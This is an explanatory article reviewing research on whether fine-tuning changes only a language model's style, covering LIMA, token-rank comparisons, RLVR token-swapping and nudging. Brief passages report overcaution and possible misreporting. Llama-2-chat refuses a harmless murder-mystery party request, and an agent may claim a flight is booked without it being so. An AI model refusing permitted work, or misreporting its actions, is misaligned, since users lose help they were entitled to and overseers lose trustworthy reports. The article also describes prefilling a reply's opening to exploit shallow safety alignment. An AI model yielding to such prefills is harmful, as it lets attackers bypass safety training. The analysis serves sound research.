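# Does fine-tuning change only a language model's style? The token-level evidence under attack and in agents

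## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning mostly changes style?

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, using trillions of examples from web pages, books and code. Developers then adjust it during fine-tuning, also called post-training, so that it answers questions and follows instructions as an assistant would.

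Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how deeply fine-tuning changes a language model. One influential view is that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and ability, and fine-tuning mostly selects its style. Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning, made one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, appeared to support this view. Most tokens barely changed, and those that changed more were largely in greetings, connecting words and refusals.

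### Tokens and context

A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens. At each position, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability given the text so far. Greedy decoding then picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the next distribution from the longer text.

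Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning, writes the probability of a whole sequence as a product of such steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given", and all the earlier tokens appear after it in each factor. Every token is therefore both output that a reader sees and part of the input to every later prediction. Even a word that gives the reader no information can change the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

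### From base model to aligned model

A base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, continues text whether or not the continuation answers a question. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the position of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Examples like this make the stylistic view of fine-tuning attractive, because both models produced the fact and only the fine-tuned one presented it as an answer.

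The fine-tuned version is called the aligned model. In this literature, "alignment" often means only training a model to behave as an assistant. Developers align models using three main methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses. Developers collect prompts with such responses and train the model to raise the probability of each response token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. They minimise the sum of −log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over the response, where x is the prompt and y the collected response, so each token contributes its own term to the training loss.

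In preference training, people or, increasingly, other AI models compare two whole responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a second model that scores responses, and then adjust the language model towards high scores. Lambert's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) gives the objective as the average score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the model in training and the model at the start of this stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use this penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, so it accounts for some of the similarity that researchers find when they count the tokens changed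 by preference training.

The newest of the three is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It trains the model on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known final number or code with a test suite, and rewards correct answers. Lambert credits the name to the Tülu 3 project of 2024 and its popularity to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model of 2025. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes how current systems combine these methods in long sequences.

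In his textbook, Lambert uses "style" to mean tone and manner. He contrasts a blunt reply to a nervous speaker with a warm one that gives much the same advice. Format is the structure of the answer, such as lists and headings. He associates supervised fine-tuning mainly with format and preference training mainly with style, but describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a way to raise performance on tasks with checkable answers. On this account, then, style covers only part of what developers now do after pretraining.

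### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Before the term RLVR existed, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It states that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", whereas alignment "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can already write in many formats, from forum arguments to encyclopedia entries, and "subdistribution" refers to the one format that, according to the hypothesis, fine-tuning selects.

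The researchers reasoned that if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they assembled 1,000 prompts with responses: 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 pieces of fiction from Reddit, 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and 200 that they wrote themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared one helpful tone. They then fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on this set alone, without reinforcement learning or preference data.

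Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading assistants of April 2023 on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a copy of its base model that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, up to sixteen times more data of the same kind did not improve helpfulness, as scored by ChatGPT. When the team added 30 sample conversations to the 1,000 examples, the share of excellent turns in live dialogue rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The researchers argued that 30 examples could not teach a model to converse, so it must already have had the ability.

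This is strong evidence that a base model holds a great deal that a little training can bring out, but much weaker evidence that the training changed only style. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples will be enough, but so do other hypotheses, since a few examples might also teach a model to decide something differently. For example, thirteen prompts in LIMA's training set were toxic or malicious to some degree, and their responses refused in part or in full and explained why. The finished model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. A refusal changes whether people get what they asked for, even if one can call it a format. Zhou and colleagues also warned that an adversarial prompt could often draw a weak response from LIMA, which human ratings of single replies to ordinary prompts would not have detected.

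The hypothesis reflects the time when it was proposed, and practice has since moved away from LIMA's thousand examples. By Lambert's figures, OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 instruction examples in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million. His textbook calls the hypothesis wrong, arguing that base models trained by reinforcement learning on math problems learn to write out long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of other reasoning tests. He accepts a related but weaker idea, that fine-tuning draws out potential the model gained in pretraining.

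Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the matter could not be settled because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" precisely enough. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough to reach high performance on many hard tasks. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought one base model to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics, where none of the unadapted base models they tried scored above 29.6%. This version of the hypothesis concerns how little information an adaptation needs and no longer mentions style. An adaptation can be small in this sense and still more than double a test score.

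### Three claims in one

LIMA's evidence was indirect, because it came from the size of the training set and the quality of the replies. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared models token by token. They had an aligned model write a reply, then gave the base model the same text up to each position and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. At more than three-quarters of positions, both models ranked the same token first. The tokens whose ranking shifted included "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "sorry", which the researchers classed as stylistic. They took the result as strong, direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

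That conclusion contains three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence:

- Few positions change. This is a count, and a computer can make it once somebody has fixed a threshold for "change".
- The changed tokens are stylistic in kind. This is a classification, and it rests on a person's judgement about what words such as "However" do.
- Behaviour therefore changes only in style. This concerns what the model ends up telling people or doing for them, and to test it one has to compare outcomes.

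Writers still conflate these claims. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, cites both LIMA's small dataset and the token comparison as support for the view that supervised fine-tuning is a "stylistic steer". But the count of changed tokens and their classification could both be correct and the claim about behaviour still be false, because neither shows how the changed tokens affect the text that comes after them.

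A connecting word can affect what a reply goes on to claim, even if the word itself states no fact. After "John studied hard, so he was", the natural next word is "able", as in able to pass the exam, while after "John studied hard, yet he was", it is "unable". In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) built sentence pairs of this sort and asked two fine-tuned models to choose between the two endings. Llama 3 8B achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.96, and Mistral 7B scored 0.80. The researchers also copied the model's internal activity at the connecting word from one sentence of a pair into the other, and at some layers this was enough to flip the answer. The task is artificial and permits only two answers. Still, "yet" is the same sort of word as "However", so a count would record it as one stylistic token even though it leads the reader to learn that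 John failed.

The same thing can happen in text that a model writes freely. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a word problem in which a boy called Aku invites four friends to his birthday and the children share 75 cookies equally. Without intervention, a small Llama model writes "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then divides by four and answers 18. When the researchers reduced the model's general tendency to favour common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted Aku, divided by five and gave the correct answer, 15. The paper offers this case only as an illustration of how a token can affect an answer, and because it uses the same fine-tuned model throughout, it doesn't show what fine-tuning changes.

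Even so, the inference from style to behaviour is not foolish. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, expect most of the likely substitutions to alter only the surface of a text, and look for the exceptions. But a count of changed tokens gives an exception the same weight as any other token, and may even hide its effects. Lin and colleagues always give the base model the aligned model's words up to the current position. If the aligned model writes "However" where the base model would not have, the count registers one shift. The two models may then agree on the whole of the next sentence, because the base model is now continuing from "However" as well.

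Refusal phrases are the clearest example of this problem. When asked to order a large pizza from Domino's, LIMA offered a link and instructions, then added that it "cannot place the order". The word "cannot" is on the list of frequently shifted tokens, but it is also the most informative word in the reply, because the user learns from it that LIMA has not ordered the pizza.

### Four harder conditions

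The original comparisons used material favourable to the claim that fine-tuning mostly changes style. The aligned model had written every reply itself, from the first token to the last, in words, in response to a user's question. Four conditions each lack one or more of these features.

In the first, an attacker has written the opening of the reply. This relies on prefilling, or fixing the first tokens of a reply so that the model must continue from them. Prefilling began as a convenience for software developers. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping preambles and enforcing a format. In a harmless example from Anthropic, the user asks for a favourite colour, the developer starts the reply with text ending in "it would be green because", and the model gives the reason. Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the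 Claude API* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models no longer accept prefilled openings, but anyone who runs an open model on their own machine controls the whole text, including the start of the reply. If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, a weakness that researchers call shallow safety alignment, an attacker will want to choose those tokens.

The second condition is a refusal midway through a reply. The model has already begun to comply with a harmful request, and to stop, it has to produce a phrase like "However" or "I cannot" where the preceding text makes it unlikely.

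The third is the tool call, which is structured output that a model uses to run a function, such as a database query or a payment. If the system receiving the pizza request had an ordering tool, a few tokens of output would place the order. An address or an amount in a tool call is substantive, and whether the model makes the call or writes a polite sentence may depend on a single token.

The last is the long run of an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading what they return. The full record of a run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory. Each result enters the context for the next step, so an early difference can affect far more text than it would in a single reply. The agent's final message may also be an unreliable account of what happened. In its engineering guidance on testing agents, Anthropic gives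 the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, which can't be determined by comparing the tokens in that message.

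## How is the change measured, token by token?

The token comparison that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023 has four steps, which later studies have copied with small changes:

1. The aligned model receives a query and writes a full reply by greedy decoding, so every token in the reply is the one it ranked first.
2. For each position t, the researchers take the query plus the first t − 1 tokens of the reply as the context.
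3. They give this context to the base model, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and they sort the tokens by that probability.
4. They look up the aligned model's token in the sorted list. Its place there is the base rank, written η.

If η = 1, both models rank the same token first and the position is unshifted. If η is 2 or 3, the position is marginal, because the base model would still be fairly likely to sample the token. If η is greater than 3, the position is shifted. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, defines the same quantity, the base rank, as one plus the number of tokens that the base model scores higher than the aligned model's token.

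One published example asks who created Superman. Llama-2-chat, Meta's aligned version of Llama 2, named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, then wrote "two American comic book". For the next token, it gave "artists" a probability of 48.35% and "writers" 45.42%. After the same words, the base model gave "writers" 58.21%, "cre" (presumably the start of "creators") 16.42% and "artists" 13.19%. The position counts as marginal because "artists" ranks third in the base model. The reply continued with "artists and writers", so the reader lost no information from the change.

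However, the two contexts are not quite identical, because Lin and colleagues put the query into a different template for each model. Llama-2-chat received its official template, which includes a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. The base model received only the query and the unfinished reply under plain headings. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from the instructions rather than the training, especially for words that concern safety.

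### KL divergence

The base rank concerns a single token at each position. To compare the whole distributions, Lin and colleagues also computed the KL divergence. With P for the aligned model's next-token distribution and Q for the base model's, the formula is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log₂( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by how likely the aligned model is to produce it. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

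Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Thank", "The" and "It", and the models are about to begin a reply. The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. "Thank" contributes 0.8 × log₂(8) = 2.4, "The" contributes 0.1 × log₂(1/8) = −0.3, and "It" contributes nothing because its probability is the same in both models. The KL divergence is the sum, 2.1 bits. The table compares this case with two others.

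| Case | Aligned model (Thank, The, It) | Base model (Thank, The, It) | Base rank of "Thank" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 2 (marginal) | 2.10 bits |
| B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 2 (marginal) | 0.03 bits |
| C | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1 (unshifted) | 0.48 bits |

Cases A and B fall into the same category, although training has reversed the distribution in A and only tipped a near-tie in B. Case C counts as no change at all, yet it has a larger divergence than B. With greedy decoding both models in case C would write "Thank" every time. With sampling, the aligned model would write it in 80% of replies and the base model in 40%, so the share of unshifted positions can hide a change that users would notice. (The order of P and Q matters too. Exchanging them in case C gives 0.55 bits.)

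### The original results

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 prompts from existing test sets. Eight hundred were ordinary requests for things such as information, advice, writing and code, including the 300 prompts on which Zhou and colleagues had tested LIMA. The other 200 were malicious requests or "red-teaming" prompts, which people write to provoke harmful replies. The conference version of the paper gives the full breakdown for three pairs of models, where all the models have about 7 billion parameters.

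| Aligned model | Base model | Fine-tuning | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-2-7b | imitation, then RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Vicuna-7b | Llama-2-7b | imitation | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | Mistral-7b | imitation | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The paper's headline figures describe only Llama-2-chat. For that model, 92.2% of tokens were unshifted or marginal, meaning they were among the base model's top three, and the other 7.8% were shifted. The paper's text loosely rounds the shifted share across the three model pairs to "5%-7%", which excludes 7.8%. The conclusion of the 2023 version gives 5–8%, which fits all three pairs.

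The gap of three percentage points between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat can't come from pretraining, because they share a base model. It could come from RLHF, different training examples or different templates, but one pair of each kind is too few to tell which.

Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, Llama-2-chat named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length, and the base model also ranked most of those tokens first. Lin and colleagues concluded that the base model already had the knowledge and that a suitable opening, such as "Thank you for asking! The", was enough to elicit it.

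The differences also shrank as replies went on, which suggests that fine-tuning matters most at the start of a reply. Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, the KL divergence fell with position, while the probability that the base model gave to the aligned model's token rose and could come close to 1 by the end. That token's average rank in the base model's predictions dropped below five soon after the fifth token.

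### Repetitions, including reasoning models

*Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis on model pairs that included the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and its fine-tuned version, with 200 prompts each from a mathematics test, a general-knowledge test and Lin and colleagues' own collection. The two models ranked different tokens first more often when the base model was less certain about the next token. The base model gave its top token a probability below one half at only 11% of positions, but those positions included more than 80% of the ones that the paper attributes to alignment.

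Fine-tuning seems mostly to affect which token is picked where the base model was uncertain. This fits the view that it mainly changes style, since there are many acceptable ways to open a reply or join two sentences. But a base model may also be uncertain about content, such as at the start of a step in a calculation. The base rank is the same in both cases, so finding out which changes matter takes an intervention, such as the token-swapping experiments that Meng, Huang and colleagues ran on RLVR-trained models in *Sparse but Critical*.

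All of Lin and colleagues' models were chat assistants from 2023. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) applied the same three categories to models they had trained to reason. They built the training data by turning programming-contest problems into word problems and running the accepted programs to get correct intermediate steps. They trained one set of models to imitate worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning, and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

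| Training in *The Imitation Game* | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The figures for supervised fine-tuning are close to those for the chat models. Reinforcement learning (GRPO) changed far less, with one token in 500 outside the starting model's top three, yet it raised average mathematics scores more in all three models studied. Qwen3-4B rose from 64.2 to 65.0 with supervised fine-tuning and to 69.0 with GRPO, Qwen3-8B from 66.7 to 69.1 and 69.4, and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 from 54.5 to 63.0 and 64.2. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which model the token shares describe, but since GRPO scored higher in all three, a smaller share of shifted tokens evidently need not mean a smaller effect on what a model can do.

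Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO also shifted different kinds of words. The frequently shifted words included "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm" and "grid" after supervised fine-tuning, and "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined" after GRPO. Zhang and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning taught the models how the training data phrases things, whereas reinforcement learning adjusted how they calculate. If so, describing the change as stylistic is accurate for supervised fine-tuning but not for RLVR. But the word lists are weak evidence for this. "Algorithm" and "grid" could equally be part of a problem's content, and the GRPO list also contains "original" and "real", which have no obvious link to calculation.

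These shares also cover less training than Lin and colleagues' do. The "base" in this study is the model before the new training, and the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had already been fine-tuned as assistants or reasoners. The 95.1% therefore applies to one further stage of training and doesn't measure how far a reasoning model has moved from a purely pretrained one.

In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of that wider kind. They checked replies from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 against three 1.5-billion-parameter models: a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a small reasoning model. Their criterion was stricter than the base rank. They counted a position as misaligned whenever the large model and the small one ranked different tokens first.

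Disagreement between an ordinary instruction-tuned model and its base fell as the reply went on and stayed low, as in the original study. For the large reasoning model, it fell to about 20% of positions, then rose again to around 30% and stayed there even as the context grew. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is not as superficial as instruction-following.

Size could account for part of the 30%, because the large model had more than twenty times as many parameters as the models it was compared with. But the small reasoning model was the same size as the other small models, had learned from similar data, and disagreed little with the large model from the start. Training therefore looks like the main cause of the gap.

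The disagreements were most common at the start of sentences, where the rate was about 40%, and fell to about 15% within several tokens. The most common words were "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "let" and "alternatively". Li and colleagues call these stylistic "thinking cues", though they argue that reasoning is more than style. In their example, a model working out the perimeter of a hexagon writes "Wait" and then rechecks whether the triangles' sides match the hexagon's. The word contains no information about the problem, but it starts a check that the model might not otherwise have made.

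*Think Outside the Policy* reports a different pattern over the length of a reasoning trace. Because traces vary greatly in length, the researchers divided each one into 100 equal parts and computed the share of shifted tokens in each part. On 500 competition-style mathematics problems, the share was roughly stable for the first 60% of the trace and then dropped steeply in models trained with GRPO. The researchers interpret the drop as a return to the starting model's habits. It might also occur because the end of a solution mostly restates what the model has already worked out.

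The two patterns are compatible because the studies measured different things. Li and colleagues compared models of different sizes and counted every difference in the top token, by absolute position. The other study compared a model with its own earlier state and counted only tokens outside the top three, by relative position. Neither pattern supports the idea that the differences are confined to the first few tokens.

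### What the counts leave out

The base model continues from the aligned model's words, so the measurement never includes a reply the base model would write by itself. Llama-2-chat's token differed from the base model's top choice at 22.3% of positions. If that rate were constant, a base model decoding greedily would depart from the aligned reply at the fourth or fifth token on average and write a different text from there. The departure would probably come sooner, because differences are more frequent early in the reply.

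Lin and colleagues' evaluation shows how different that text can be. They had the Llama 2 base model answer the 1,000 prompts by itself, using the same plain template as in the token comparison. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated its helpfulness at 3.05, against 4.10 for Llama-2-chat. ChatGPT rated safety on the 200 malicious and red-teaming prompts, giving the base model 1.57 and the chat model 5.00. In the token comparison, these two models had the same top token at more than three-quarters of positions.

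This also complicates the finding that shifts shrink later in a reply. Fine-tuning may have changed the model's later predictions less, or the base model may be picking up the reply's tone and structure from the words already there. After two polite, well-organised paragraphs, a base model will tend to continue in the same way. The average KL divergence by position would fall in either case, and the original experiment had no condition that could separate the two explanations.

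For the same reason, a factual error can add very little to the count. Asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7b-Instruct answered that it had not. Its base model correctly answered that the company was now Meta when Lin and colleagues prompted it with a few sample exchanges, a method they call URIAL. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning can make a model forget. Most of the wrong answer follows from its first word, "No". Once that word is in the context, a base model would probably rank "did not change its name" highly too, so the count would record only one or two changed positions even though the whole reply was false.

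Llama-2-chat's replies averaged 247 words, and many words take more than one token, so 7.8% means more than 19 shifted tokens in an average reply. The percentage is the same whether all of those tokens belong to greetings or one of them decides the answer. It also depends on the reply's length. If a model refuses in its first few words and then adds a hundred words of predictable advice, the advice lowers the percentage, but the refusal is just as decisive.

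The boundary at third place is a convention, too. Counting every position where the top token differs would raise Llama-2-chat's figure from 7.8% to 22.3% and GRPO's from 0.2% to about 5%. The probability of a third-ranked token can also vary greatly. In the Superman example, the base model's third-ranked token had a probability of 13.19%, while Llama-2-chat's had 3.29%.

Even an accurate count would not show that training had changed only style, because training meant to add knowledge can produce similar numbers. *ADEPT* (2025) studied continual pretraining, which trains an existing model on further text, usually to teach it a new field. It applied the same categories on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After conventional continual pretraining of the full model, 5.61% of positions were shifted in one comparison and 4.37% in another. These figures are about the same as those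 for Vicuna and Mistral-7b-Instruct, though they are not strictly comparable because MMLU differs from open-ended chat.

The material was also narrow, consisting of replies to single requests in a chat. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

### Who decides what is stylistic?

Lin and colleagues classify tokens less exactly than they count them. They report the share of shifted positions to a tenth of a percentage point, but say only that "most" of the shifts involve stylistic tokens. They judged this by looking at the tokens that shifted often and describing what such words do. Many of the examples, such as "Hello", "Thank", "glad" and "Additionally", are easy to accept as stylistic.

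The three lists of frequently shifted tokens also contain words that are harder to classify as style or content, such as "never", "always", "truth", "harmful" and "programming". Including "never" or "always" can determine whether advice is good or bad, but the lists don't show how each word was used. The first entry in all three lists is the end-of-text marker, since base models tend to keep writing after they answer. Stopping is arguably a matter of format, but it also determines what the response leaves out.

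Refusals are the most consequential case. Lin and colleagues count refusal words as style, but they also say that models learn words such as "However", "Instead" and "sorry" to "prevent LLMs from generating harmful or inaccurate information". A token that keeps harmful information out of a reply changes the reply's content.

One of their case studies shows the same effect on a harmless request. A user asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat to suggest a creative twist for a murder mystery. It replied that it "cannot suggest or promote any harmful or illegal activities" and proposed a scavenger hunt or a puzzle-solving event instead. The reply scored 4 out of 5 for clarity and 1 for helpfulness.

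## Can a few changed tokens change the outcome?

Llama-2-7b and its chat version ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions, but to reproduce the chat model's reply, the base model would have to agree at every one. If the positions were independent of one another, the chance of agreeing on the first 20 tokens, or about a sentence, would be

0.777²⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%. A higher rate of agreement only delays the split. *RAST* (2025), a paper on transferring reasoning from small models to large ones, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with its version trained by reinforcement learning (RL). Given the RL-trained model's text, the base model recovered 95.22% of it. At that rate, the chance of full agreement is about 38% for 20 tokens, but less than 1% for 100.

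Independence is only a rough assumption. Lin and colleagues found more differences near the start of a reply, which makes an identical first sentence less likely than the formula suggests. But *Nudging* showed that differences also cluster where the base model is uncertain, so some replies may contain many and others hardly any, which would make an identical first sentence more likely. If the models agreed on 95% of tokens in half of all replies and on 60.4% in the other half, the average would still be 77.7%, but the chance of an identical first sentence would be about 18%.

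The calculation also concerns only wording, and two replies can differ from the second word onwards and still give the same advice. Bigelow and colleagues propose that replacing one token with another likely one can change the outcome of the text, not just its wording. In their example, a model trying to identify the British head of state writes "The current year is" and then either 2021 or 2024, which lead to different monarchs. To measure how often this happens, researchers need tasks with outcomes they can check, and most have used mathematics problems with a single correct answer.

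### Swapping tokens between two models

Meng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team published the most detailed experiment of this kind in March 2026. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tight limits on how far training could move the model. The other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets each update raise a token's probability further. The main test was AIME 2024, 30 problems from a difficult American school competition, with 32 responses to each.

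The team measured change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's distribution with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Here D is the KL divergence. Unlike KL, JS is the same whichever model comes first, and it is at most log 2 (about 0.69 with natural logarithms). In the earlier three-token example, JS is about 0.31 in case A, 0.006 in case B and 0.09 in case C. It therefore detects the change in case C, which is classified as unshifted by base rank, and is close to zero for the near-tie in case B.

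On the RL-trained models' own responses, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. To find out whether the remaining positions mattered, the team used a procedure called cross-sampling:

1. One model writes a response while the other reads along.
2. At each position, both models compute a next-token distribution from the text so far.
3. If the JS divergence exceeds a threshold, which was between 0.03 and 0.1 for these models, the next token comes from the second model. Otherwise it comes from the first.
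4. The token joins the text, and both models continue from there.

In the forward direction, the base model writes and the RL-trained model supplies the swapped tokens. The reverse direction switches their roles. The researchers could also cap the number of swaps and let the model doing the writing finish alone after reaching the cap.

| Test | Training | Model that writes | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
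|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RL-trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RL-trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RL-trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
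| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base | 230 (6.5%) | about 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RL-trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, about 38 tokens from the SimpleRL model tripled the base model's accuracy, bringing it level with the SimpleRL model. Swapping about 29 tokens from the base model into the SimpleRL model's responses undid the whole gain. DAPO had improved the model much more, and transferring or removing its gain took several times as many tokens, though no more than about a tenth of the response. These counts exclude swaps where both models chose the same token. Including those swaps raises the SimpleRL counts to 75 and 51.

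Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gain didn't depend on one decisive token. The positions also mattered. Swapping tokens at random positions in the DAPO test improved accuracy only slowly.

Part of this result follows from the design. A base model that takes the RL-trained model's token wherever the two clearly differ will behave almost like the RL-trained model, so it should score about the same. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran the extreme version of the experiment in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, using greedy decoding and replacing the base model's token at every position where the top choices differed. The corrected model matched the RL-trained model's accuracy exactly, which was almost guaranteed because every token it wrote was now the RL-trained model's top choice.

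Akgül and colleagues needed to change only 1.0–4.1% of tokens across four pairs of models, and the design did not guarantee that so few would be enough. It also did not guarantee that the small differences below Meng and colleagues' threshold would be harmless, since hundreds of them could have added up. As a control, Akgül and colleagues inserted random tokens from the base model's top 20 instead, and accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse.

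The RL-trained model, though, read the whole text at every position, and each of the 38 tokens it supplied depended on what the base model had just written. Someone therefore couldn't give the base model these tokens in advance as a short hint.

### How much comes from the opening?

The first few tokens of a response can have a large effect by themselves. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) gave a base model the first 20 tokens of solutions by a simplified version of its RL-trained counterpart. The base model then continued the solutions and performed nearly as well as the fully trained model. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar effect from only two tokens. To find the cause, the paper tested whether models had learned from their training data to associate particular tokens with reasoning.

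Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated the effect of the opening from that of later choices on 120 AIME problems. GRPO training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Their version of cross-sampling used the RL-trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4% of positions, and the base model's tokens everywhere else. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training.

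All of these mixed responses began with "Alright". When the researchers forced the base model to begin with that word and let it write the rest itself, it scored 13.2%, achieving about a third of the gain from training. The exact share is uncertain, because "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the base model's own score ranged from 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. Still, "Alright" contains no information about any of the problems, and anyone sorting tokens by kind would call it stylistic.

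Swaps after the opening contributed more, adding another 5.2 percentage points. They occurred throughout the response but were more frequent near the beginning. The base model still wrote 96% of the tokens, but the solutions were different and averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

### Nudging a base model

*Nudging* (2024) had earlier reported a similar effect in chat models but drew the opposite conclusion from it. In its method, a large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The small model typically contributed about 10% of the tokens.

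The researchers paired the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the 7-billion-parameter chat model. Across 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, the base model alone averaged 33.8% and the small chat model alone averaged 42.5%. Together they averaged 57.9%, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter chat model's 56.7%.

In one question, Doxa ate one slice of an apple cut into eight, her sister ate one more than Doxa, and her brother ate one more than her sister. The base model added 1 + 1 + 1 to find the total and answered three. With nudging, the reply began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step", worked out each person's share and correctly answered six.

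Most of the inserted words were formatting or transitions, and the base model wrote most of the facts and calculations. The researchers concluded that alignment and core abilities are largely separable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3 and suggested that a few stylistic words can narrow the range of texts a base model then writes.

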